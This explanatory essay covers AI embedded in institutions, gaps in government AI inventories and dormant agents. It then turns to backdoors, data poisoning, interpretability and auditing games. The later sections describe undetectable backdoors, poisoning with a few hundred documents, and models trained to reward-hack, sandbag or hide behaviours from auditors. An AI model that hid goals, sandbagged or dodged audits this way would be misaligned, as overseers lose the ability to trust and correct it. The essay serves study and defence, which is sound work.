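# AI hidden inside networks and institutions, and why it is hard to inspect

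## What the concern is and where it came from

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that works as part of a larger network, product or institution, usually without a visible interface. Email services use it to filter spam, banks use it to check card payments, and employers use it to sort job applications. Some people believe the gravest danger from AI comes from these systems, and that robots and chatbots draw attention away from them. They often add that such systems are hard to find, understand, test, monitor and remove once an organisation depends on them.

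Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, raised a version of this concern with more than thirty US governors on 15 July 2017, at a National Governors Association meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. He told them that people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed "so ethereal". According to Inverse, Musk considered a "deep intelligence in the network" the most dangerous threat, though killer robots are easier to picture. GeekWire reported him as saying that such an intelligence could start a war with fake news, false press releases and spoofed email accounts, which make messages appear to come from someone else.

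Musk also gave an example of how this might happen, in which an AI has the goal of raising the value of a portfolio heavy in defence shares, which rise when war looks likely. The AI routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone and sends the combatants an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk was thinking of the Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not believe an AI had caused that disaster.

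The AI in the story has an ordinary commercial goal, and it doesn't need to hate anyone or control a weapon. People do the shooting because they believe a false message, and they may never learn that an AI sent it. The story was a thought experiment in 2017, and Musk did not explain how a trading program would gain access to flight routing or why investigators would fail to trace the tip.

Musk wanted a federal regulator set up before the harm occurred. In *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, Morris (2017) reported Musk's argument that companies could not slow down by themselves because shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. When John Hickenlooper, then governor of Colorado, asked what leaders should do, Musk answered that they should first learn as much as possible about the technology. This advice assumes that officials can learn what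 they need by examining the technology, which the second half of the concern puts in doubt.

### What AI researchers answered

Within days, the science magazine Discover had put Musk's warning to five specialists, whose replies it printed in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the talk of existential threat a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons. He opposed a new regulator and wanted research on "AI guardians", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales found the remarks alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to be at least 50 years away. Martin Ford, who wrote a book on automation and jobs, thought the fear was legitimate but probably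 30 to 50 years early, and worried that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said that machines have no values apart from human ones, so a wider range of people should take part in building them.

None of them addressed the remark about the network. They were answering Musk's broader warning about machines that surpass human intelligence. The program in his defence-stocks story would need skill at deception and access to other people's systems, but it would not need to surpass people at everything. The forecasts by Walsh and Ford also look far too long now, so an answer that relies on them is much weaker.

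Other parts of the replies have lasted better, and they don't depend on superintelligence. Walsh agreed that governments should start regulating at once, but he meant the "stupid AI" already in use: biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, harvesting of personal data, and distortion of political debate. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, came closest to the network Musk described. He said that AI was going into almost every algorithm and system then being built, and that its builders had to attend to transparency, accountability and traceability.

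### Two claims, which need different evidence

The concern combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that AI working out of sight is more dangerous than AI people can see. The second is that embedded systems are hard to inspect. A lender's scoring program may be thoroughly opaque and still do no worse than refuse loans unfairly, in which case the second claim holds and the first does not. Conversely, engineers might understand a power-grid controller very well and still be unable to prevent a disaster when it fails.

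Musk defended the ranking partly by arguing that people neglect what they cannot picture. That is plausible, but a neglected danger is not necessarily a large one, and supporting the ranking would require comparing the harm that hidden and visible systems can do. The two also overlap more than his contrast suggested. At the same meeting, he worried about a "fleet-wide hack" of self-driving cars, which are visible robots that depend on a network. He said that Tesla would let drivers override any command sent over the air.

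The claim about inspection is much older than Musk's speech, and it is easier to study because investigators can check it system by system. It also helps support the ranking, since a fault that nobody can see has longer to do damage.

### Older forms of the claim about inspection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs". He had already made the argument in a journal article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He argued that a team works on a large software system for years, adding techniques until it runs. By the time the organisation relies on it, most of the original programmers have left, and no person or small group understands how it works. His examples were the systems that selected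 targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.

Weizenbaum concluded that officials end up making decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. He argued that these rules also become immune to change, because anyone who alters a system without understanding it is likely to break it, and too many people depend on it for anyone to switch it off. He also wrote that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" He credited part of this to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), who had warned in 1960 about the speed of machines. Wiener wrote that people may be able to understand a machine's behaviour in principle, but only manage to do so long after the machine has finished its task.

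Weizenbaum cited as evidence an accident on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once. He feared a similar error in a system that commanded nuclear missiles. The example is weaker than it sounds, since people noticed the failure and traced it to a program. He gave no examples of failures involving conventional weapons, saying that censorship kept the number of such failures from the public.

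Weizenbaum contrasted the military patchworks with Mathlab, a program for doing mathematics. Program errors aside, a user who doubts one of Mathlab's results is disputing a specific mathematical theory, and can look that theory up. Weizenbaum later remarked that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. His student Ronni Rosenberg quoted that remark and developed the point in her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980). She argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is asking and for what purpose, and is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it.

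He also conceded in the 1976 book that all understanding stops at some level. Natalie, a programmer and grandchild of his, has reproduced the passage on a blog. People count out change without knowing the axioms of arithmetic, and it does them no harm. So the fact that nobody understands a system completely proves little. The important question is whether somebody understands it well enough to predict its failures, correct it and take responsibility for it.

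Today's AI does poorly by that standard because it usually lacks the kind of theory that made Mathlab easy to check. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews teaching notes on Weizenbaum, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue: a person may know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Weizenbaum thought this could be a problem even if the move was good. *The Limits of Computation*, an article that reads ELIZA alongside present-day chatbots, quotes him as saying that computers might reach correct judicial decisions, but always on bases that no human being should accept. That is a moral position, and someone who cares only about accuracy can reject it. His point about change is harder to reject, because even an accurate system needs repair when the world changes.

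In his 2011 McKinsey Quarterly article *The second economy*, the economist W. Brian Arthur described what happens in the three or four seconds after a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in machine. Computers look up the flight, the passenger's travel history, the security agency's records, the seat and the lounge entitlement, and they may adjust the seating to balance the aircraft. Twenty years earlier, a person at a counter had handled the check-in. Similarly, for freight passing through Rotterdam, a portal that scans radio tags and dispatches the goods automatically had replaced people with clipboards.

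Arthur called the sum of these processes a second economy, "vast, silent, connected, unseen, and autonomous". By autonomous he meant that people may design it but do not directly run it. From a rough calculation, he expected it to match the physical economy in size within about two decades. He worried about jobs, and did not suggest that the systems were dangerous or that engineers could not examine them. But he gave a reason, missing from Weizenbaum's account, why ordinary people stop noticing such systems. The check-in computers dropped from view without anyone hiding them, because they worked and because the counter where a traveller might have asked a question had gone. Arthur took the idea further in a line from 2017, included in his *The Autonomous Economy*, which says that intelligence has moved out of workers' brains and into the exchanges among algorithms.

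The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that much of the opacity was deliberate. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how one becomes the other. Pasquale applied both meanings to banks, credit raters and internet companies, which he said record everyone else while keeping their own methods secret. They protect those methods through real secrecy (locks and passwords), legal secrecy (contracts and statutes that forbid insiders to talk) and obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents.

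Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". Calling it remediable sets him apart from Weizenbaum. A legislature can require a firm to release an explanation that its lawyers are withholding, but if the firm's own engineers have no explanation, disclosure produces documents that nobody can use. Pasquale saw part of this difficulty. Financiers had responded to transparency rules by making their transactions even more complicated, and he thought regulators should then limit the complexity directly. He considered secrecy the bigger obstacle at technology companies, but that judgement is less secure for AI whose rules no programmer wrote.

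### Three senses of "hidden"

People who call an AI system hidden may mean any of three things.

- Its presence is unknown. An analytics firm scores an employee as "unreliable", to use one of Pasquale's examples, and never tells her that it has done so.
- Its workings are opaque. A borrower knows that a credit score exists and what the number is, but cannot find out exactly how the credit agency arrived at it.
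- Its behaviour is concealed. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes only while the test lasted. This was conventional software, but an AI system could mislead its examiners in the same manner.

A system can be hidden in one of these senses and open in the others, and it can be hidden from one group and plain to another. Each kind of hiddenness also needs a different remedy. Telling the employee about her score lets her know that the system exists, but not how it calculates the score. A full account of how an engine works on the test bench would not have revealed how Volkswagen's cars behaved on the road.

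### Some basic terms

Suppose a water company uses AI to forecast how much water a town will need tomorrow. The forecasting program is a model, which turns inputs, such as the weather and last week's consumption, into an output using a calculation that comes largely from data. Programmers set up the general form of the calculation. A process called training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit past examples. The weights determine what the model does. A large modern model has billions of them, and an engineer can print out every one and still not know why a forecast went up.

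A person has black-box access to a weather forecasting model if they can only enter weather data and read the forecasts. They have white-box access if they can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations.

The pumps and valves run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as water works, power grids and factories. A mistake in these computers can empty a reservoir, whereas a mistake in the office computers that handle email and billing usually produces a wrong document.

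A forecasting model only produces numbers. If the company connects a model to tools, accounts and other software so that the model can carry out a task over many steps, the result is an AI agent. Such an agent might read the forecast, check the stock of chlorine, log in to a supplier's website, place an order and email the manager. A sequence of steps may be harmful even if each step is harmless, so the company will want a log, an automatic record of what a system did and when. A log covers only the events that somebody configured it to record.

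An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. The water company's auditor might check whether forecasts stayed within an agreed margin of error and whether a person approved every large order. The auditor normally starts from an inventory, a list of the AI systems that the organisation runs or depends on. If the chlorine-ordering agent is not on the list, the auditor will probably never look at it.

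## How AI enters organisations without being listed

The water company's chlorine-ordering agent could be missing from the inventory even though nobody set out to hide it. Whoever compiles the inventory has to rely on records that the company keeps for purposes other than tracking AI. The purchasing department keeps contracts so it can pay suppliers. The IT department keeps lists of installed software and accounts, and it monitors network traffic for intruders. Some AI leaves almost no trace in these records.

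### Four routes and the records that show them

| Route | Contracts | Software list | Network traffic | Account list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier adds AI in an update | Only if the supplier has to change the terms or give notice | Shows the product but not the new feature | Often looks the same, because data still goes to the same supplier | No new account |
| A product calls a model that another company hosts | Shows the seller, and sometimes lists the host as a subcontractor | Shows only the product | Shows the host only if the call starts on the customer's own computers | Usually nothing, because the seller holds the account with the host |
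| Staff adopt a tool themselves | Nothing, though an expense claim may exist | Only if they install something | Shows use on the office network but not on a personal phone | Only if they sign in with a work account |
| An agent stays after its job has ended | Shows the platform but not the agent | Shows the platform at most | Nothing while the agent is idle | Shows the agent if it has its own account |

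AI most often enters organisations through software updates. Suppose a firm bought an email program years ago, and this month's update adds an AI feature that ranks incoming messages by importance. The contract and the product's name stay the same. To find such features, somebody would have to check the supplier's release notes and the settings page for every product the firm owns.

The US government no longer tries to list such features one by one. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which tells federal agencies what to put in their yearly AI inventories, calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every use of off-the-shelf AI. It lists 20 common uses that agencies may report collectively, unless a particular use is "high-impact", roughly one that serves as the main basis for a consequential decision. Most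 of the 20 are office conveniences such as transcribing meetings, but the list also includes writing computer code and managing cybersecurity controls.

The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) shows how little such an inventory may contain. It records the use of AI to sort incoming email with a "Y" for yes, the product name M365 Copilot and an estimate of 1 to 100 users. It does not show which offices use the feature or what happens to a message that the feature ranks last.

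The second route adds a company that the customer may never have dealt with. A recruitment product might summarise job applications by sending them to another firm's model. If the product runs on the seller's servers, the customer's network logs show only data going to the seller. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir. A search of only the department's contracts with Anthropic would miss that use.

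The federal inventory has a similar gap. OMB's form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model inside the vendor's product or the company that hosts it. Brookings found details of how the system was developed for only about 1,600 of the 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory. Contractors had worked on around 63% of those 1,600.

Staff can bring in AI without it appearing in any of the four records. An engineer who photographs a maintenance report and gives it to a free chatbot on her own phone signs no contract, installs nothing on a company computer and uses no work account. If she does the same at her desk, the network logs will show a connection to the chatbot's address, but somebody has to recognise it. Otherwise the company has to ask her, and she may not want to answer if the rules forbid what she did.

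The fourth route starts with an agent that somebody set up on purpose. Suppose a finance team builds one in March to match a year's invoices with payments. By June nobody runs it, but it can still log in to the accounting system. The account list is the best place to look for it, but it may not appear there if it uses an employee's login or has an access key written into its settings.

The security company Arrakis studied thousands of its customers' AI agents over 12 weeks and published the results in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reported that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. An outsider could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a web request without proof of identity. Of all the agents, 19% used access keys that never expired. Tal Baron,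 the chief executive of Arrakis, said that in most companies no one is responsible for an agent, so no one removes it.

A security vendor, Arrakis, produced these figures about its own customers, and it benefits if the problem looks large. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect than the 60-day one. The figures also include only agents that Arrakis could find. They are good evidence that companies leave agents in place with working access, but they don't show how many were missing from the companies' own lists.

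### What government inventories leave out

US law requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, including AI embedded in other systems. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that about half, 1,818, were deployed or in a pilot. The rest included uses that agencies were still developing or had retired.

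Government Executive put the growth in agencies' listed AI uses since 2024 at 105% and Brookings put it at 69%, because they started from different totals for 2024. Neither percentage is a good measure of how much the agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting, with no major change in actual use. The agency had begun to include research and development uses. If she is right, NASA's 2024 list contained only about 4% of the uses it would have listed under its 2025 approach.

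OMB's inventory rules exempt the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems and most AI used for basic or applied research. Brookings notes that the inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that the Trump administration launched in 2025. The Justice Department listed 315 entries but said its inventory was incomplete because it had withheld some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

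OMB also lets agencies drop a retired AI use from the inventory after listing it as retired for one year. Its form has no field for whether anyone closed the system's accounts, so a forgotten agent could disappear from the inventory while it still had access to the network.

Even listed entries can be uninformative. Agencies had to describe testing, monitoring and appeal procedures for deployed high-impact uses, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those entries lacked some of the required information. Some agencies also fail to give each use a permanent identifier, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has disappeared or been renamed.

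Congress's audit office, GAO, examined an earlier round of AI inventories from 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which had listed a total of 1,241 AI uses. Only five gave comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 inventories had gaps and inaccuracies, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Thirteen agencies left out required items such as the office responsible for a system. Federal News Network reported that the auditors also found duplicates and entries that were not AI. GAO worked from the uses that agencies had reported, so it assessed the quality of those entries but did not count the systems that agencies failed to list.

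Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The government introduced it in 2021, and it became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, counted 125 published records in 2026.

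The same article reports that the government met its target for the end of 2025. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded their associated public bodies. A department could therefore meet the target while running a tool it had never identified, or one it had adopted after March.

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using, were testing or had recently tested. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 22, or 5%, were in the public Dutch algorithm register.

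That percentage makes the register look worse than it was. Organisations did not have to register every system, and the 433 included 167 current experiments, 141 discontinued systems and only 120 systems in use. But even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of them.

The auditors relied on what the organisations told them and did not check whether it was correct or complete. They left out military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative. A few organisations said they were not sure whether they had any systems that European law was about to ban.

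The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Only 41 were for high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated category that European law permits. Coverage was very uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while neighbouring Amstelveen had not joined. Only 6 of the 25 safety regions, which organise fire services and disaster response, had published anything.

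A blank in the Dutch register could mean that an organisation uses no algorithms or that nobody there has looked. The American rules deal with this better by requiring an agency that uses no AI to notify OMB and post a statement saying so on its website. The statement could still be wrong, but an auditor can check it.

Dutch ministries agreed to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and all of them did, according to the interior ministry's annual report on government operations, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*. But the ministries decide for themselves which systems are high-risk, and the Court of Audit had warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category to avoid the strictest rules. The interior ministry has since commissioned government auditors to examine the register's quality and completeness, including whether the risk categories are correct.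 The Dutch data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory for government bodies, as Privacy-Web reported.

### Power, water and other infrastructure

Less is known about AI in infrastructure. The research institute RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes "limited visibility" of where and how operators use AI, how dependent they are becoming on it, and whether they could recover if it failed. The evidence is scattered across sectors, and there is no widely adopted method for combining it.

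This description is the reason for the project, not a result of it. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications. They plan to track how much AI an operator uses, what could make that use fragile, and how well the operator has prepared for failure. An inventory would help mainly with the first. For example, a water company might list its forecasting model correctly but have nobody left who can run the pumps without it.

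Operational technology also makes one of the four records, traffic logs, less complete. Lee (2026) argued in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that many operators monitor their office networks but not the networks that run their equipment. An AI controller in a pumping station could then exchange data with the pumps all day without appearing in the IT department's traffic logs.

Robert M. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He cites his company's finding that organisations with comprehensive monitoring of operational technology contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Those incidents were not failures of AI, and companies that invest in monitoring may also be better prepared in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that poor visibility makes containment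 much slower.

### Estimating what an inventory has missed

An organisation can estimate how many systems it has missed by searching twice, using different methods, and seeing how far the results overlap. Ecologists use the same technique to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 is the number of systems that the first search finds, n2 is the number that the second finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total.

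Suppose a network scan finds 120 AI systems, a purchasing review finds 90, and 60 systems appear in both. The scan found 60 of the 90 systems in the purchasing review, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the AI systems in the organisation, the total is 120 ÷ 2/3 = 180. The two searches together found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different systems, so an estimated 30 were missed by both.

Chance alone makes the result uncertain. With these numbers, a standard 95% range for the total is about 161 to 198, so between 11 and 48 systems could be missing. The method also assumes that the organisation did not add or remove systems between the searches, and that the investigators can recognise the same system in both lists. If ten systems appear under different names in the two lists, the true overlap is 70 and the estimate should be about 154. Missing identifiers, like those in the US inventory,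 would make such mismatches more likely.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the searches are independent, meaning that a system's chance of turning up in one search does not depend on whether it turned up in the other. Suppose the organisation also has 60 free chatbot accounts that employees use on their own phones. The purchasing review misses them because nobody paid for them, and the scan misses them because they never touch the office network. The true total is now 240, but both searches return the same results as before, so the formula still gives 180. The searches have missed 90 systems, three times the estimated 30.

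The estimate is too low because the investigators measured the scan's success on systems that the purchasing review had already found, which were easier to find than the rest. The scan caught two thirds of those systems but only half of all 240. If the searches had been independent, about 45 systems would have turned up in both, instead of 60, and the formula would have given the right total. Whenever two searches tend to miss the same systems, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate comes out too low.

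The estimate can also be too high if each search mostly finds what the other misses, because the overlap will then be small. For example, a network scan is good at finding free online tools, while a purchasing review is good at finding expensive equipment on isolated networks. Systems that leave no trace in either search are the greater worry, because no calculation from the two lists will reveal them. AI that arrives in an update is one example, since the contract and the network traffic may both look the same as before. Interviewing staff or reading suppliers' release notes would add more than a second scan.

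Using the Dutch survey and the Dutch register as the two searches in the formula would be a mistake, because they covered different organisations and followed different rules. Government bodies also reported on themselves in both, so a system that its organisation had forgotten would probably be missing from both.

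## Why examining and testing a model can miss what it will do

Suppose the water company has found its forecasting model and wants to know whether the model is reliable. Its engineers can look inside the model or run it and watch the results. When an ordinary program does something odd in a test, engineers can look up the code that caused it. But they mostly have to rely on tests to judge a trained model, which can pass a very large number of them and still fail later.

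### Why weights do not read like code

An ordinary pump controller might contain the instruction "if the reservoir falls below two metres, start pump 3". An engineer can find that line, see what triggers it and check that two metres is the right level. Each line still means something even when a program becomes so large that, as Weizenbaum complained, nobody can understand the whole.

A single weight usually has no such meaning. Suppose a small forecasting model has to keep track of how hot the day is (t) and whether it is a public holiday (h). Training might lead the model to store each fact in a number of its own, but it might also lead it to store them as

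a = t + h and b = t − h

A forecasting model can store heat and holidays as two mixed numbers, a = heat + holiday and b = heat − holiday. Its forecasts will be just as good as if it stored them separately, because later steps can recover the heat as (a + b)/2 and the holiday as (a − b)/2. But an engineer who looks only at a will see a number that rises both on hot days and on holidays, and doesn't represent either one alone. Large models mix many facts this way. They also seem to store more facts than they have numbers, which works because only a few of the facts matter at any moment.

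Interpretability research tries to undo this mixing. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one chosen property, such as whether a text is in French, from a model's internal numbers. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which splits the internal numbers into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, but they then have to work out what each one means.

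These tools can locate some planted behaviour quite precisely. Several research groups have studied harmless language models that switch from English to another language when a fixed sequence of words appears. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines three such models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, and traces the trigger to early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. The trigger largely takes over parts the model already uses to write in the other language. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

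The same experiments show how an examiner could go wrong. The features that detected the trigger in *LLM Forensics* did not necessarily control the switch of language, so an engineer who removed them might leave the behaviour in place. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes still classified the text as English well into the model's later layers, after the trigger had taken effect. The signal was in a form that those probes don't measure.

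In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare text that contained it with text that did not. An inspector who receives an unfamiliar model cannot make that comparison, even with white-box access, which many inspectors lack. As of 2026, researchers can often use interpretability to confirm a suspicion, and sometimes to find and disable the part of the model responsible. They cannot use it to work out everything a model will do from its weights.

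### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical examination can reveal one. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

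If the bank has only black-box access, the firm can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an application on which the altered model and an unaltered one disagree would be as hard as forging a signature, so the bank could query both models for years without finding a difference. This guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can read the weights, and such a bank might notice that something had been added.

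Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, but only for certain simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In these cases, the bank cannot tell whether the firm has tampered with the model, even with the full weights and the training data. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The bank cannot distinguish these numbers from truly random ones.

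"Cannot" here means that no efficient algorithm can do it, where an efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard for every such algorithm. For the white-box results, these problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and finding a dense cluster hidden in a random network. Cryptographers use assumptions of this kind to protect real communications, but nobody has proved them.

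The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, and says nothing about how common they are. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box result extends to other popular training methods, which would include those behind today's large models. They also discussed ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it:

- The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the training correctly. This works if the bank is buying only computing power, but is much harder if it is also buying expertise.
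- The bank could add random noise to each application, which may destroy the trigger. It has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless.
- The bank could train the model a little further. The signature-based backdoors can survive this, and whether the white-box ones can is an open question.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, later showed that the threat is narrower when an attacker can plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so anyone else with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoned examples cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker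 and resisted reconstruction.

This result offers limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs a representative set of inputs that contain the trigger, and may only get one after an attack. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor, since it concerns working out the trigger rule once somebody has the examples.

Poisoning matters because an attacker doesn't have to run the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model's training data was more than 40 times the size of the smallest's. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage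 of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives the number as around 250 documents. The leading models today are far larger than 13 billion weights, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation, but the 2025 study gives no reason to think that size protects them.

### Detection methods that work, and what they need

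Few attackers are likely to use cryptography, and researchers can now find many ordinary backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase by analysing the weights, without running the model or knowing that it had a backdoor. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had prepared for it, and the preparation did not make the backdoor any less effective.

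Other methods run the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The same paper cites probes that detected when a model was about to misbehave. Given one case of imminent misbehaviour and one ordinary case, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. They also needed no information about the trigger, but they might fail on a different family of models or against an attacker who trained a model to evade them.

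*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead compares the suspect model's internal calculations with those of a clean reference model. The examiner needs only harmless text and doesn't have to guess the trigger or the behaviour.

A company that buys a product containing somebody else's model will rarely have a clean copy of the model for comparison, and may not have the weights either. A method from *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) suits such a company better, because it needs only black-box access and a set of clean examples. The method applies to models that sort texts into categories, such as those that moderate comments or route customers' messages. The examiner asks the model for a short reason along with each label, and checks whether the text supports that reason. Liu and Zou tested the method on two models, five datasets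 and four common types of attack, and it beat every rival detector in every case. Attackers who adapted to the method could still evade it.

A detector can also fail by flagging clean models. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an automated auditor read samples of a model's output and judged whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in all 10 runs on a model with a backdoor and in 9 of 10 runs on a clean one. If one model in ten had a backdoor and these rates held, a "yes" would raise the probability of a backdoor from 10% to only about 11%. Asking the auditor to name the trigger was more useful, because only the model with the backdoor contained the real trigger.

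### Auditing games

A more realistic test of auditors is to have one group of researchers hide something in a model and another group look for it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

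The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the training data contained documents describing the flaws, which gave the successful teams a strong clue. Later games made the task harder.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test, which could lead an evaluator to believe that a dangerous model is harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers and one sandbagger for an honest model.

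Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts didn't expose the sandbaggers, because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered the probes.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. Training on other kinds of question did not, so a developer needs an example of the right task. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved the honest models as well. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it, and a developer can remove it without knowing whether it is there. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their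 abilities for reasons of their own.

Games between human teams are slow, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave the investigation to an AI agent. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue.

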